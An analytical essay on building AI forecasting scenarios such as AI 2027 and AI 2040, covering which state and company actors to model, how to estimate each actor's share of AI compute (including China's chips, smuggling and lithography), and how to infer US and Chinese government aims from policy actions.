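| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
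| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. The remaining probability covers other possibilities, including an indefinite halt. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", a looser description that should therefore get a higher probability. The estimates also change quickly. By early August, Lawfare was already asking Kokotajlo why he had changed his.

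Third countries have much less to do. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. It places the crucial chip companies in America, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Canada hosts Chinese data centres and Mongolia hosts American ones so that, if the deal collapsed, each superpower could destroy its own data centres before the other seized them. Yet in Hamamoto's account the rest of the world also receives 45% of compute and robots, mainly for nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. By the inclusion test, at least some of these countries should therefore count as actors. In the short sketch of Plan C, some do act independently: a coalition including Britain, France, India and Japan pushes for a deal that would let its members build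 frontier AI themselves.

The covert project matters because a government that cheated would build one. Astral Codex Ten puts the chips that inspectors would miss at 1.5% of the total, and says a project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project gives the covert project in the scenario less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. A reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, in which case China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. Whether cheating is worthwhile therefore depends on the goals the modeller assumes China has, as well as on how many chips it can hide.

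Actors other than China might also cheat on a treaty. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that both governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders could. A modeller can give a government's secret project the same aims as the government and track only its chips separately. A project run by a rogue agency or company also needs its own aims. Without a treaty, a government has little reason to split its chips between open and secret projects, so the modeller can leave the covert project out.

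### The critics and the authors' answers

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario oversimplifies both governments. In the story, an alarmed president quickly compels companies to cooperate, reorganises their computing and commits the country to a decade of inspections. In reality, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, and agencies have overlapping powers. The states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties.

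His main objection about China is that its leaders could understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that they have to share with foreign inspectors. He also thinks the scenario gives each country the other's strengths, so that America can suddenly direct its industry and China can suddenly open its institutions to auditors.

Friedman says the same of third countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the EU, cloud providers and equipment makers all have their own interests, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. The Dutch government restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China under American pressure, which is some evidence for the "short leash" view. However, the United States was asking for much less than a worldwide inspection system designed by two superpowers.

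The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of how the actors settle disputes. In 2031 of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The President and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The post argues that an international agreement is supposed to replace such confrontations with a procedure, and that governments would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to each other without one. It suggests that the scenario's writers may trust the new institution because they model it as a "point mass", with no internal incentives that could go wrong.

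In its reply, the AI Futures Project said that it had debated how much structure to impose, that it would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. It accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that America would then have more. Kokotajlo has partly conceded the point about domestic politics, telling Lawfare that he might regret a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China, since serious American regulation would realistically come first and make a deal easier. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the deal would involve hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, like the Americans and Soviets during the Second World War, rather than two leaders signing a treaty.

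These answers address the stipulation better than the simplified governments. The authors can reasonably assume that a president adopts their policy, because they are recommending it. But they also predict what would follow, and that depends on whether Congress funds the inspectors and whether the next president keeps the agreement. According to Friedman, their analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, so they don't expect each of the two governments to act as a unified decision-maker throughout.

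The group simplifies companies too, and the racing branches of *AI 2040* keep the single leader and close followers of *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that there is a trade-off between plausibility and detail. This supports including few actors. Stating how far the followers are behind also shows how long the leader could pause before somebody overtook it, which is what the leader most needs to know. In Plan C, the leading company pauses, its competitors catch up, and it starts again.

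But the followers need separate entries if the model is meant to forecast whether they would all slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help pace development. Fortune (2026) then reported experts' view that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted rules that would bind all of them. A model with one typical follower can't show which of the real followers would accept such rules.

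### When to open up a government

Splitting a unitary actor into the people and institutions that make its decisions is most useful when a decision needs the consent of several bodies that might disagree, or when the scenario is long enough for power to shift among them. A ten-year inspection system is one example, because a president can't build and pay for it alone. A single decision-maker is a fair approximation for a cyberattack, which a president can order within hours.

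Suppose there is a 30% chance that a president wants a binding AI treaty with China. If the Senate would then approve it half the time, and the courts would leave the necessary domestic rules in place 80% of the time, the chance of a working treaty is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12%. The president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, which raises the chance to 24%, but a successor could abandon that more easily. A model that treats the US government as a single actor would give 30% and would not show how long the agreement might last.

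For the United States, it often makes sense to start with the president and the leading companies and add other bodies when the plot involves them. Congress matters when a policy needs money or a new law, and the courts matter when a company can sue. Agencies matter when they disagree about a policy or lack the staff to carry it out. State governments can usually stay in the background unless data centre construction limits progress.

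China has similar divisions. Party leaders set the direction, ministries write and enforce the rules, provinces and cities compete for data centres and factories, and companies decide what to train. In 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, although several had planned to order it. A model that treated the companies and the state as one actor would miss this disagreement but still get the result right, because the regulator prevailed.

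Outsiders see much less of China's internal disputes than of America's, so separate numbers for each ministry would mostly be guesses. It may be better to treat China as one actor and run the scenario twice, once with leaders who mainly want the most capable AI and once with leaders who would accept weaker AI to keep control of it. If the results differ a lot, the modeller can look for evidence about who in the Communist Party holds which view.

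Modellers can split a company into several actors in the same way. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes a game in which Tencent and Alphabet each have two players, a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. Every turn, each organisation has a limited amount of AI talent to divide between research and products, and a company's two players might well disagree about the split.

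### Putting the state and its companies together

A state and its AI companies can be separate actors, partners under contract, or a single merged actor.

If the government and the companies are separate actors, the government sets rules and the companies decide what to do within them. The modeller has to give both sides aims and allow companies to lobby, sue or move abroad. Plan C without domestic regulation is an example, since it relies on a company choosing to give up part of its lead. *AI 2040*'s main story also keeps them separate, as each country regulates its own companies while everyone can check what the others are doing.

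Under a contract, the government provides things such as money, electricity or security, and receives services or some control in return. OpenBrain's relationship with the White House in *AI 2027* works this way for most of the story. The modeller has to state what each side provides, what the company may refuse, and what officials can find out. What officials can find out matters because the company knows its models better than the government does and could hide a problem. Friedman notes that outside evaluators would reduce this gap, but wouldn't by themselves give the government the legal authority or competence to act on what they found.

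A merged actor has one set of aims and one pool of resources. In Plan B, the big American developers' staff, compute and algorithms go into one project under the president's ultimate control. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the companies, which he thought politicians would find hard to resist if they really believed in superintelligence. Plan B includes something close to such a takeover but ties it to sabotage of China. A president could also take over the companies and then negotiate.

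Merging companies changes how much compute the leading project can use, as well as the number of decision-makers. If five companies have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units of compute, the leader can use 30 when they are separate, while a merged project can use 100. If compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, that increase equals about a year and a half of growth. The scenario should therefore specify what triggers a merger and how long it takes, because a year of lawsuits, resignations and relocation would use up most of the gain.

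## Dividing computing power among actors

Once a scenario has its cast, each actor needs an amount of compute. Few developers publish a figure, so modellers usually start from the world's stock of AI chips and work down:

frontier compute = world stock × actor's share × fraction devoted to frontier development.

The share is the part of the world's AI compute that the actor can use, whoever owns it. The last term excludes compute used for other purposes, such as choosing which adverts people see. If the world has 20 million H100e, a company can use 10% of them, and half of that supports its most advanced models, its frontier compute is 1 million H100e.

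The stock is the easiest of the three to estimate because chipmakers report their sales. Shares are harder to estimate, and the fraction is the hardest because it depends on the actor's goals.

### How *AI 2027* divides the world's chips

Dean projects 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, up from 8.5 million at the end of 2024. He divides both totals by owner and then by user, since some owners rent chips to other companies. For example, Microsoft and Oracle rent them to OpenAI, and Amazon rents them to Anthropic.

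Dean estimates each owner's computing power mostly from its spending. Microsoft announced $80 billion of AI spending for 2025. Dean assumes that 70% of it would go to servers, at about $23,000 per H100e, which buys 2.4 million H100e. Companies pay different prices per H100e, so a company's share of spending can differ from its share of compute. In 2024 Google gained about 1 million H100e for $22 billion, helped by chips of its own design, while Microsoft spent $32 billion, nearly all of it on Nvidia chips, and gained 800,000.

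| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| The leading AI company itself | – | 6% |
| Rest of the US | 18% | 9% |
| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

(Amazon's 16% is what the other shares leave over.)

The list of compute users looks quite different. OpenAI represents whichever company is ahead. The figures for Google, Meta and China cover only compute used for frontier development.

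| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Google | 6% | 16% |
| Meta | 4% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China | 2–3% | 12% |
| Rest of the US | 23% | 11% |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

The two lists are inconsistent about xAI. Dean says that xAI uses exactly the chips it owns, but the lists have it owning 9% of the world's compute in 2027 and using 12%. The 12% is probably a slip. With the chips that Google, Meta and China use for other purposes included, the users' shares for 2027 total 103% to 104%, and replacing xAI's 12% with 9% brings the total to about 100%.

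An actor can use only part of its frontier compute for a training run, because it also needs chips for experiments, generating training data and serving customers. Dean therefore adds a fourth factor, the share of compute used for training. While the leading company trains Agent-2, the model that China later steals, the world has about 38 million H100e. The company uses 14% of them and puts 36% of that share into training, or 1.9 million H100e. Over about eleven months, at 40% of theoretical speed, these perform roughly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Dean expects training runs to take only 20% of the company's compute by the end of 2027, and research experiments to take 35%.

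### China's 49-fold increase

Dean's figures for China show how much can depend on the last term of the formula. China's frontier compute is

- end of 2024: 8.5 million × 14% × 20% = 0.24 million H100e
- end of 2027: 100 million × 13% × 90% = 11.7 million H100e

This is a 49-fold increase in three years. Growth in the world's stock accounts for a factor of 11.8, and a slight fall in China's share for a factor of 0.93. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from the assumption that China will move most of its AI compute into a national frontier effort. If China kept devoting 20% of its AI compute to frontier work, that work would have 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2027.

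OpenAI's compute grows almost as much over the same period, by a factor of 47, but this is because its share of the world's chips rises from 5% to 20%. OpenAI has to find money, data centres and suppliers to increase its share, whereas China in this forecast mostly has to redirect chips that its companies already use. A determined government could presumably redirect chips faster than anyone could build the equivalent data centres, although the companies' existing customers would lose out.

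The forecast gives two values for the starting fraction. Dean uses 20% when he describes late 2024, but says China previously devoted 40% when he explains the 2027 figure. Starting from 40%, China has 0.48 million H100e in 2024, the increase is 25-fold, and the change of strategy accounts for only a factor of 2.25 of that. The lower figure fits the rest of the forecast better, because 20% of China's 14% is 2.8% of world compute, close to the 2–3% he gives for China's frontier effort, while 40% would make it 5.6%. China ends with 11.7 million H100e in both cases, so the choice doesn't affect the scenario's plot, but the wrong growth rate would mislead anyone who used it to project further ahead.

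The 90% figure matters more. It gives China 59% as much frontier compute as the leading American company at the end of 2027, compared with 26% if the figure were 40%, and 13% if it were 20%. Whether China is a close or distant rival therefore depends almost entirely on this figure, which describes a political decision and can't be determined by counting chips.

China's overall share also involves some judgement. The 14% for 2024 is the 9% that the four big Chinese companies own plus half of the 9% in the "rest of the world" category, on the reasoning that many of those chips are in Malaysia and Singapore and serve Chinese users or end up in China. The same rule would give 10.5% for 2027 instead of 13%. Dean also expects smuggling to other Chinese organisations, which may account for the difference.

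### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

A modeller starting now can use estimates of past purchases for the base year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's total, with almost 4 million of it from its own TPU chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's later analysis of the same data. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

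These figures start from chipmakers' sales. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those two companies and all of Huawei's AI chips to China. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't fully break down. Most projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" probably fall in this group, with customers mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. A modeller therefore can't get separate shares for most middle powers from this data.

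Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to the next company in the supply chain, often a firm that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. If the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, a three-month delay makes the working total about 18% smaller than the total sold. For xAI, Epoch AI instead counts chips in operating data centres, so xAI looks slightly smaller than it would under the method used for its rivals.

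Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that leading developers were using at the end of 2025, with 90% ranges, are:

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

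A table of chip owners would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely. It would also make Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, appear to have about three times the computing power it uses, because the lab uses only about a third of the company's chips. The rest go to cloud customers, search and advertising. Combining Google's figure from a list of owners with Anthropic's from a list of users would count some chips twice, since Anthropic rents chips from Google.

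The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google allocates its chips, and because it is unclear what counts as frontier work. Epoch AI tries to leave out advertising systems, for example, but has no firm rule for whether to count models that generate video. It has not yet published figures for Chinese developers, so a modeller still has to guess the fraction for them.

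### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published data support anything from 5% to 17% for China's current share of AI compute, depending on how one counts.

| Method | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought officially | just over 5% |
| The same, plus a central estimate of smuggled chips | about 8% |
| Chips that ended up in China, from customs and production data | about 10% |
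| Electrical power of Chinese-owned chips | 11–12% |
| Known computing clusters | 15–17% |

Official purchase figures omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news reports of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of it from two companies' alleged shipments. Epoch AI assumes that investigators find roughly a quarter of diverted chips, and its median for this method is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, for a median of 700,000. At the top of the combined range, China's share would be about 13%, and most of its compute would be smuggled.

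Nvidia had already sold these chips, so they are part of the world total. The modeller should move them from other customers to China, not add them to the total. Customs records give a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The same page estimates that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

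The ownership figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting them was generally legal under American export controls as of early 2026, and Epoch AI names ByteDance as one of Oracle's cloud customers. A scenario about who can train a model this year should add rented chips to China's total and subtract them from the total of whoever would otherwise use them. If the United States cuts off access during a crisis in the scenario, China would lose the rented chips but keep smuggled chips already in the country, so the two should be counted separately.

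The choice of unit has about as large an effect. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e, for the same chips. The two percentages imply that China's chips deliver about 40% as much compute per watt as everyone else's. Measuring compute in gigawatts can also understate growth. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025 in gigawatts but more than quadrupled in H100e, because the newer chips were more efficient.

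Gigawatts suit questions about electricity grids, or comparisons between regions that use the same hardware, as Europe and America do. H100e is better for estimating what an actor could train, although it converts chips by their peak speed on paper, and Huawei's chips may fall further short of that speed in practice. Gigawatt figures can also differ in what they include. Epoch AI counts only the maximum sustained power of the chips, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much.

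The largest estimate of China's share comes from lists of known clusters. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by the University of Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized countries pool their resources to build frontier models. Their chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100e in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. The total, 1.39 million, is less than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using two months later.

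Both sets of numbers come from Epoch AI, but the chart uses its database of computing clusters, which contains only sites that researchers have identified. The ownership data start from sales, so they include chips whose location nobody has published. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. The chart's totals are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a coalition or its rivals could assemble. The percentages are also less useful because the known clusters probably aren't a representative sample. China's share of the chart is 17%, about three times its share of official chip sales.

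Combining these corrections gives a rough estimate of China's frontier compute at the end of 2025. Official purchases and domestic production come to about 1.2 million H100e, and the central estimate for smuggling brings the total to about 1.9 million. If 20% of that supported frontier development, China had about 0.4 million H100e for frontier work, less than SpaceXAI. If 90% did, it had 1.7 million, about as much as OpenAI, though divided among several competing companies. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of 4.5 depending on this unknown fraction, but by a factor of less than two across the whole range for smuggling, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

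### Projecting shares by region

*Europe 2031* divides compute among regions instead of companies, and projects their shares rather than taking them from past sales. It estimates that world AI compute will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. It starts from Dean's forecast but slows the growth, from a factor of about 2.2 a year now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because the industry can't get enough of the machines that print the most advanced chips. As a check, it calculates that about 700 such machines could produce 780–870 GW of AI chips from 2026 to 2031 if they made nothing else. Half of that is 390–430 GW, just above the projection.

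The regional shares come from different kinds of evidence:

- Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to slightly above 5% in 2031. This comes from a database of existing and announced data centres, which reach almost 21 GW by 2031, with 37% of Europe's capacity in France.
- China's share rises from about 11% to 15%, following unpublished work by the AI Futures Project.
- The rest of the world reaches about 11%, based partly on announced projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.
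- The United States gets what remains, slightly less than 70%.

America's share is a remainder, so any errors in the other shares affect it. If half of the announced European projects never happened, the American share would rise by nearly three points, regardless of what was built in America. The 15% for China is also a share of power. If its chips remained 40% as efficient as other countries', it would have only about 7% of the world's H100e.

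In the scenario's epilogue, Europe pursues a much more ambitious policy and reaches 15% by 2031, which would be about 56 GW. The world total stays the same, on the assumption that chip factories are already working near full capacity and that data centres in Europe would only change where the chips go. Other regions must therefore lose what Europe gains. The United States loses about nine percentage points, because American companies build more of their data centres in Europe, and Europe uses its position in the chip supply chain to get more American chips for its own projects. China loses about 1.5 points as some American exports go to Europe instead. It loses so little because it is already replacing Western chips with its own. The rest of the world loses slightly, since some chips that would have gone to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia go to Europe. (These losses add up to a little more than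 Europe's gain, presumably because of rounding.)

Holding the total fixed is useful, and many national AI plans would look less impressive if their writers had to identify who would get fewer chips as a result. But the 15% measures compute located in Europe. If an American company owns the data centre and trains its own models there, Europe gains jobs, tax revenue and some bargaining power, but not a frontier developer. The formula therefore shouldn't count the extra gigawatts as European frontier compute without adjustment.

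### What limits each country

An actor's share of computing power can grow only as fast as its new capacity allows. Each year's new capacity is either the compute of the chips the actor can obtain or the compute its completed sites can power, whichever is smaller. Sites and power are the more immediate constraint for most American allies, while for China it is chips.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China. An American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs it about $550 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double and $338 million if it loses typical state tax incentives. Speed therefore largely determines how the countries rank. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval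 to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

The paper is about where companies will invest, but a scenario can use its timings directly. A data centre approved in January 2027 would open in January 2029 in the United States and in July 2030 in Germany. If world compute grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, the German centre's share of the world total on its opening day would be less than a third of the American centre's share on its own. The real delay would be longer, because the timings exclude the first stages of planning and land permits. The timings can also change abruptly. With an extra year's delay, the United States falls from second place to fifth, and a prolonged war in the Gulf would take the Emirates from first to sixth.

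China struggles to make enough good chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies the main bottlenecks as memory and lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

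The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* applies the Dutch company ASML's lithography development times to China. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The immersion version, which focuses light through water, can make chips at the 7-nanometre level, which TSMC reached in 2018. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make better chips, and only ASML sells them.

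One method assumes that China will take as long as the world's chip industry did, which began work on DUV in 1988 and was making 7-nanometre chips commercially 30 years later, in 2018. China's main lithography company dates from 2002, which suggests 2032, and other starting points give dates as late as 2038. The second method compares China's machines with ASML's earlier ones. China's best reported DUV prototype in 2025 resembled what ASML had in 2007, and ASML's customers needed another 8 to 11 years, which suggests 2033 to 2036. For EUV, the two methods give 2038–2044 and 2037–2039. The AI Futures Project therefore starts from estimates of the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. Both dates refer to large-scale commercial production, not a working prototype.

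These dates could easily be wrong by several years, because only one company provides a precedent. China knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers, and can spend state money without expecting an early profit. AI might also speed up the research. But China's suppliers of lenses and materials have much less experience than ASML's, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to test domestic machines while they could still import them.

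More recent news supports the earlier end of the range for DUV. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. TrendForce (2026) puts planned output at about five this year. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, so five more would add little capacity even if they worked as well as ASML's. Chipmakers would also still have to learn to use them for 7-nanometre production. The Chinese EUV prototype can generate EUV light but has not yet produced a working chip. For a scenario that ends in 2028, modellers can reasonably assume that China depends on imported and stockpiled machines throughout. For one that runs to 2040, like *AI 2040*, they should try several dates for both technologies, because China's share of compute in the last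 few years could depend heavily on those dates.

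## Establishing what governments are trying to do

The share of China's compute that goes to frontier work depends on what its government and companies want, and a modeller can't learn that from chip counts. A modeller has to infer a government's aims from what officials say, fund and require, and from what they give up when their goals conflict.

### How much an action shows about an aim

An action is good evidence of an aim if a government with other aims probably wouldn't have taken it. As a formula,

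odds after = odds before × (chance of the action with the aim ÷ chance without it).

Suppose a modeller sees a 30% chance that a government wants to lead the world in AI at almost any cost. Its president then gives a speech promising to lead the world. If a government with this aim would give such a speech 90% of the time, and one without it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 39%. Suppose the government instead gives up a valuable trade deal to protect its lead. If a government with this aim would do that 60% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time, the probability rises to 72%. Ten speeches like the president's would raise it to 96% if the modeller treated each as independent evidence, but the speakers may all be following the same brief, so repetition adds less than this calculation suggests.

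By this standard, declarations usually rank lowest, then budgets, then binding rules. Choices that governments make when their aims conflict rank highest.

Declarations are easy to make, and officials write them for an audience. Their wording can also change while the policy stays the same. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. His reason, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". An American document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary software. Official mentions of superintelligence would rise sharply that autumn, and an analyst counting them could easily mistake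 the rise for a new aim.

Budgets are more informative than official statements because money spent on one priority can't be spent on another. However, announced totals often mix public money with private investment that officials hope to attract. Governments also pay for different things. The US government spends little on training frontier models because American companies fund this themselves, so its budget understates its interest in them.

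A government that makes binding rules loses some support among the people they bind, but it may not enforce the rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. When the Commerce Department formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, it conceded that the rule "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

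A government's choices between conflicting aims can mislead a modeller who is wrong about what the government believes. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, defended selling a weaker Nvidia chip to China by arguing that Chinese developers would become dependent on American technology. An official who believes this can approve the sale and still want China to stay behind in AI as much as the sale's opponents do.

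### The United States

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, and packages of American chips, models and software for allies to buy. It also proposed stricter enforcement of chip export controls. Promoting exports can conflict with controlling them, since chips sold abroad earn money and spread American technology, but Chinese developers may end up using them.

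Which policy the government compromises on depends on what it means by winning. A commentary from that month, AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), describes three possibilities. A government that wants a military victory guards its best systems closely, while one that wants an economic victory sells them as widely as it can. A government can also sell on conditions that draw its customers into an alliance, which was the idea behind the Diffusion Rule. The commentary characterizes the Action Plan as mainly economic, but adds that factions in Washington were still fighting over each decision.

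The record on chips supports that warning:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Published the Diffusion Rule, under Biden |
| April 2025 | Began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, which in effect stopped sales |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
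| December 2025 | Said it would allow the H200, in return for 25% |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

In April the administration stopped the H20, but in December it approved the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing performance. A modeller who inferred America's aim from the April decision would have expected the administration to block the H200 as well.

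The November rule targets the chips that Chinese companies rent in countries such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies from China or about 20 other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 750 H100s). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the main effect as closer scrutiny of sales to data centres that serve outside customers. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

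The rule's details give some indication of its purpose. At the speed Dean assumes, 750 H100s would take more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training, so the threshold does not restrict small customers. The rule also exempts the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use. Both features are consistent with trying to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models while letting ordinary business continue.

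But the timing suggests the rule could also be a bargaining chip or a response to critics at home. The administration issued it on the day Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings, and the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

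The departments also disagreed with one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood both sides, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Commerce eventually issued a rule that it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed.

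The next few months will be a better test of whether security outranks trade. Data centre operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule has survived Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, where the chip dispute stayed unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs out on January 10. Security probably comes first if the rule is still in force after both dates and officials refuse most licences, while trade probably does if Trump suspends the rule in return for soybean purchases.

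There is less evidence that the administration wants to restrain its own companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. A government might start this way because it wanted to slow development or because it wanted to avoid passing a law. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said America opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". A penalty for a company that failed its audit would be much better evidence of restraint than the accord.

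All this describes one administration. The House has already passed a bill to extend export controls to rented chips, and the Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections. A scenario that runs past January 2029 needs a separate set of aims for the next president, with wider uncertainty ranges.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Some analysts think China's leaders want to build superintelligence before the United States does. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a US "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach human-level general AI first. Others think Beijing mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy and to have a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off. In a scenario based on the first view, China might put 90% of its AI compute into frontier work, as Dean assumes for 2027, while in one based on the second it would need much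 of that compute to serve factories, hospitals and phone users.

Official plans mostly support the adoption view. In its "AI+" programme of August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It called for research to improve the underlying models but set no comparable target for the capability of China's best model. In April 2025, Xi had told the Politburo that Chinese AI should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. In its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for both AI+ and "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

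The largest state funds follow the same priorities. The third round of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan in capital, while a national AI fund set up in 2025 has 60 billion. Neither figure includes spending by companies and local governments. But a government planning a long race would also build chip factories, so this spending doesn't help much in distinguishing the two views.

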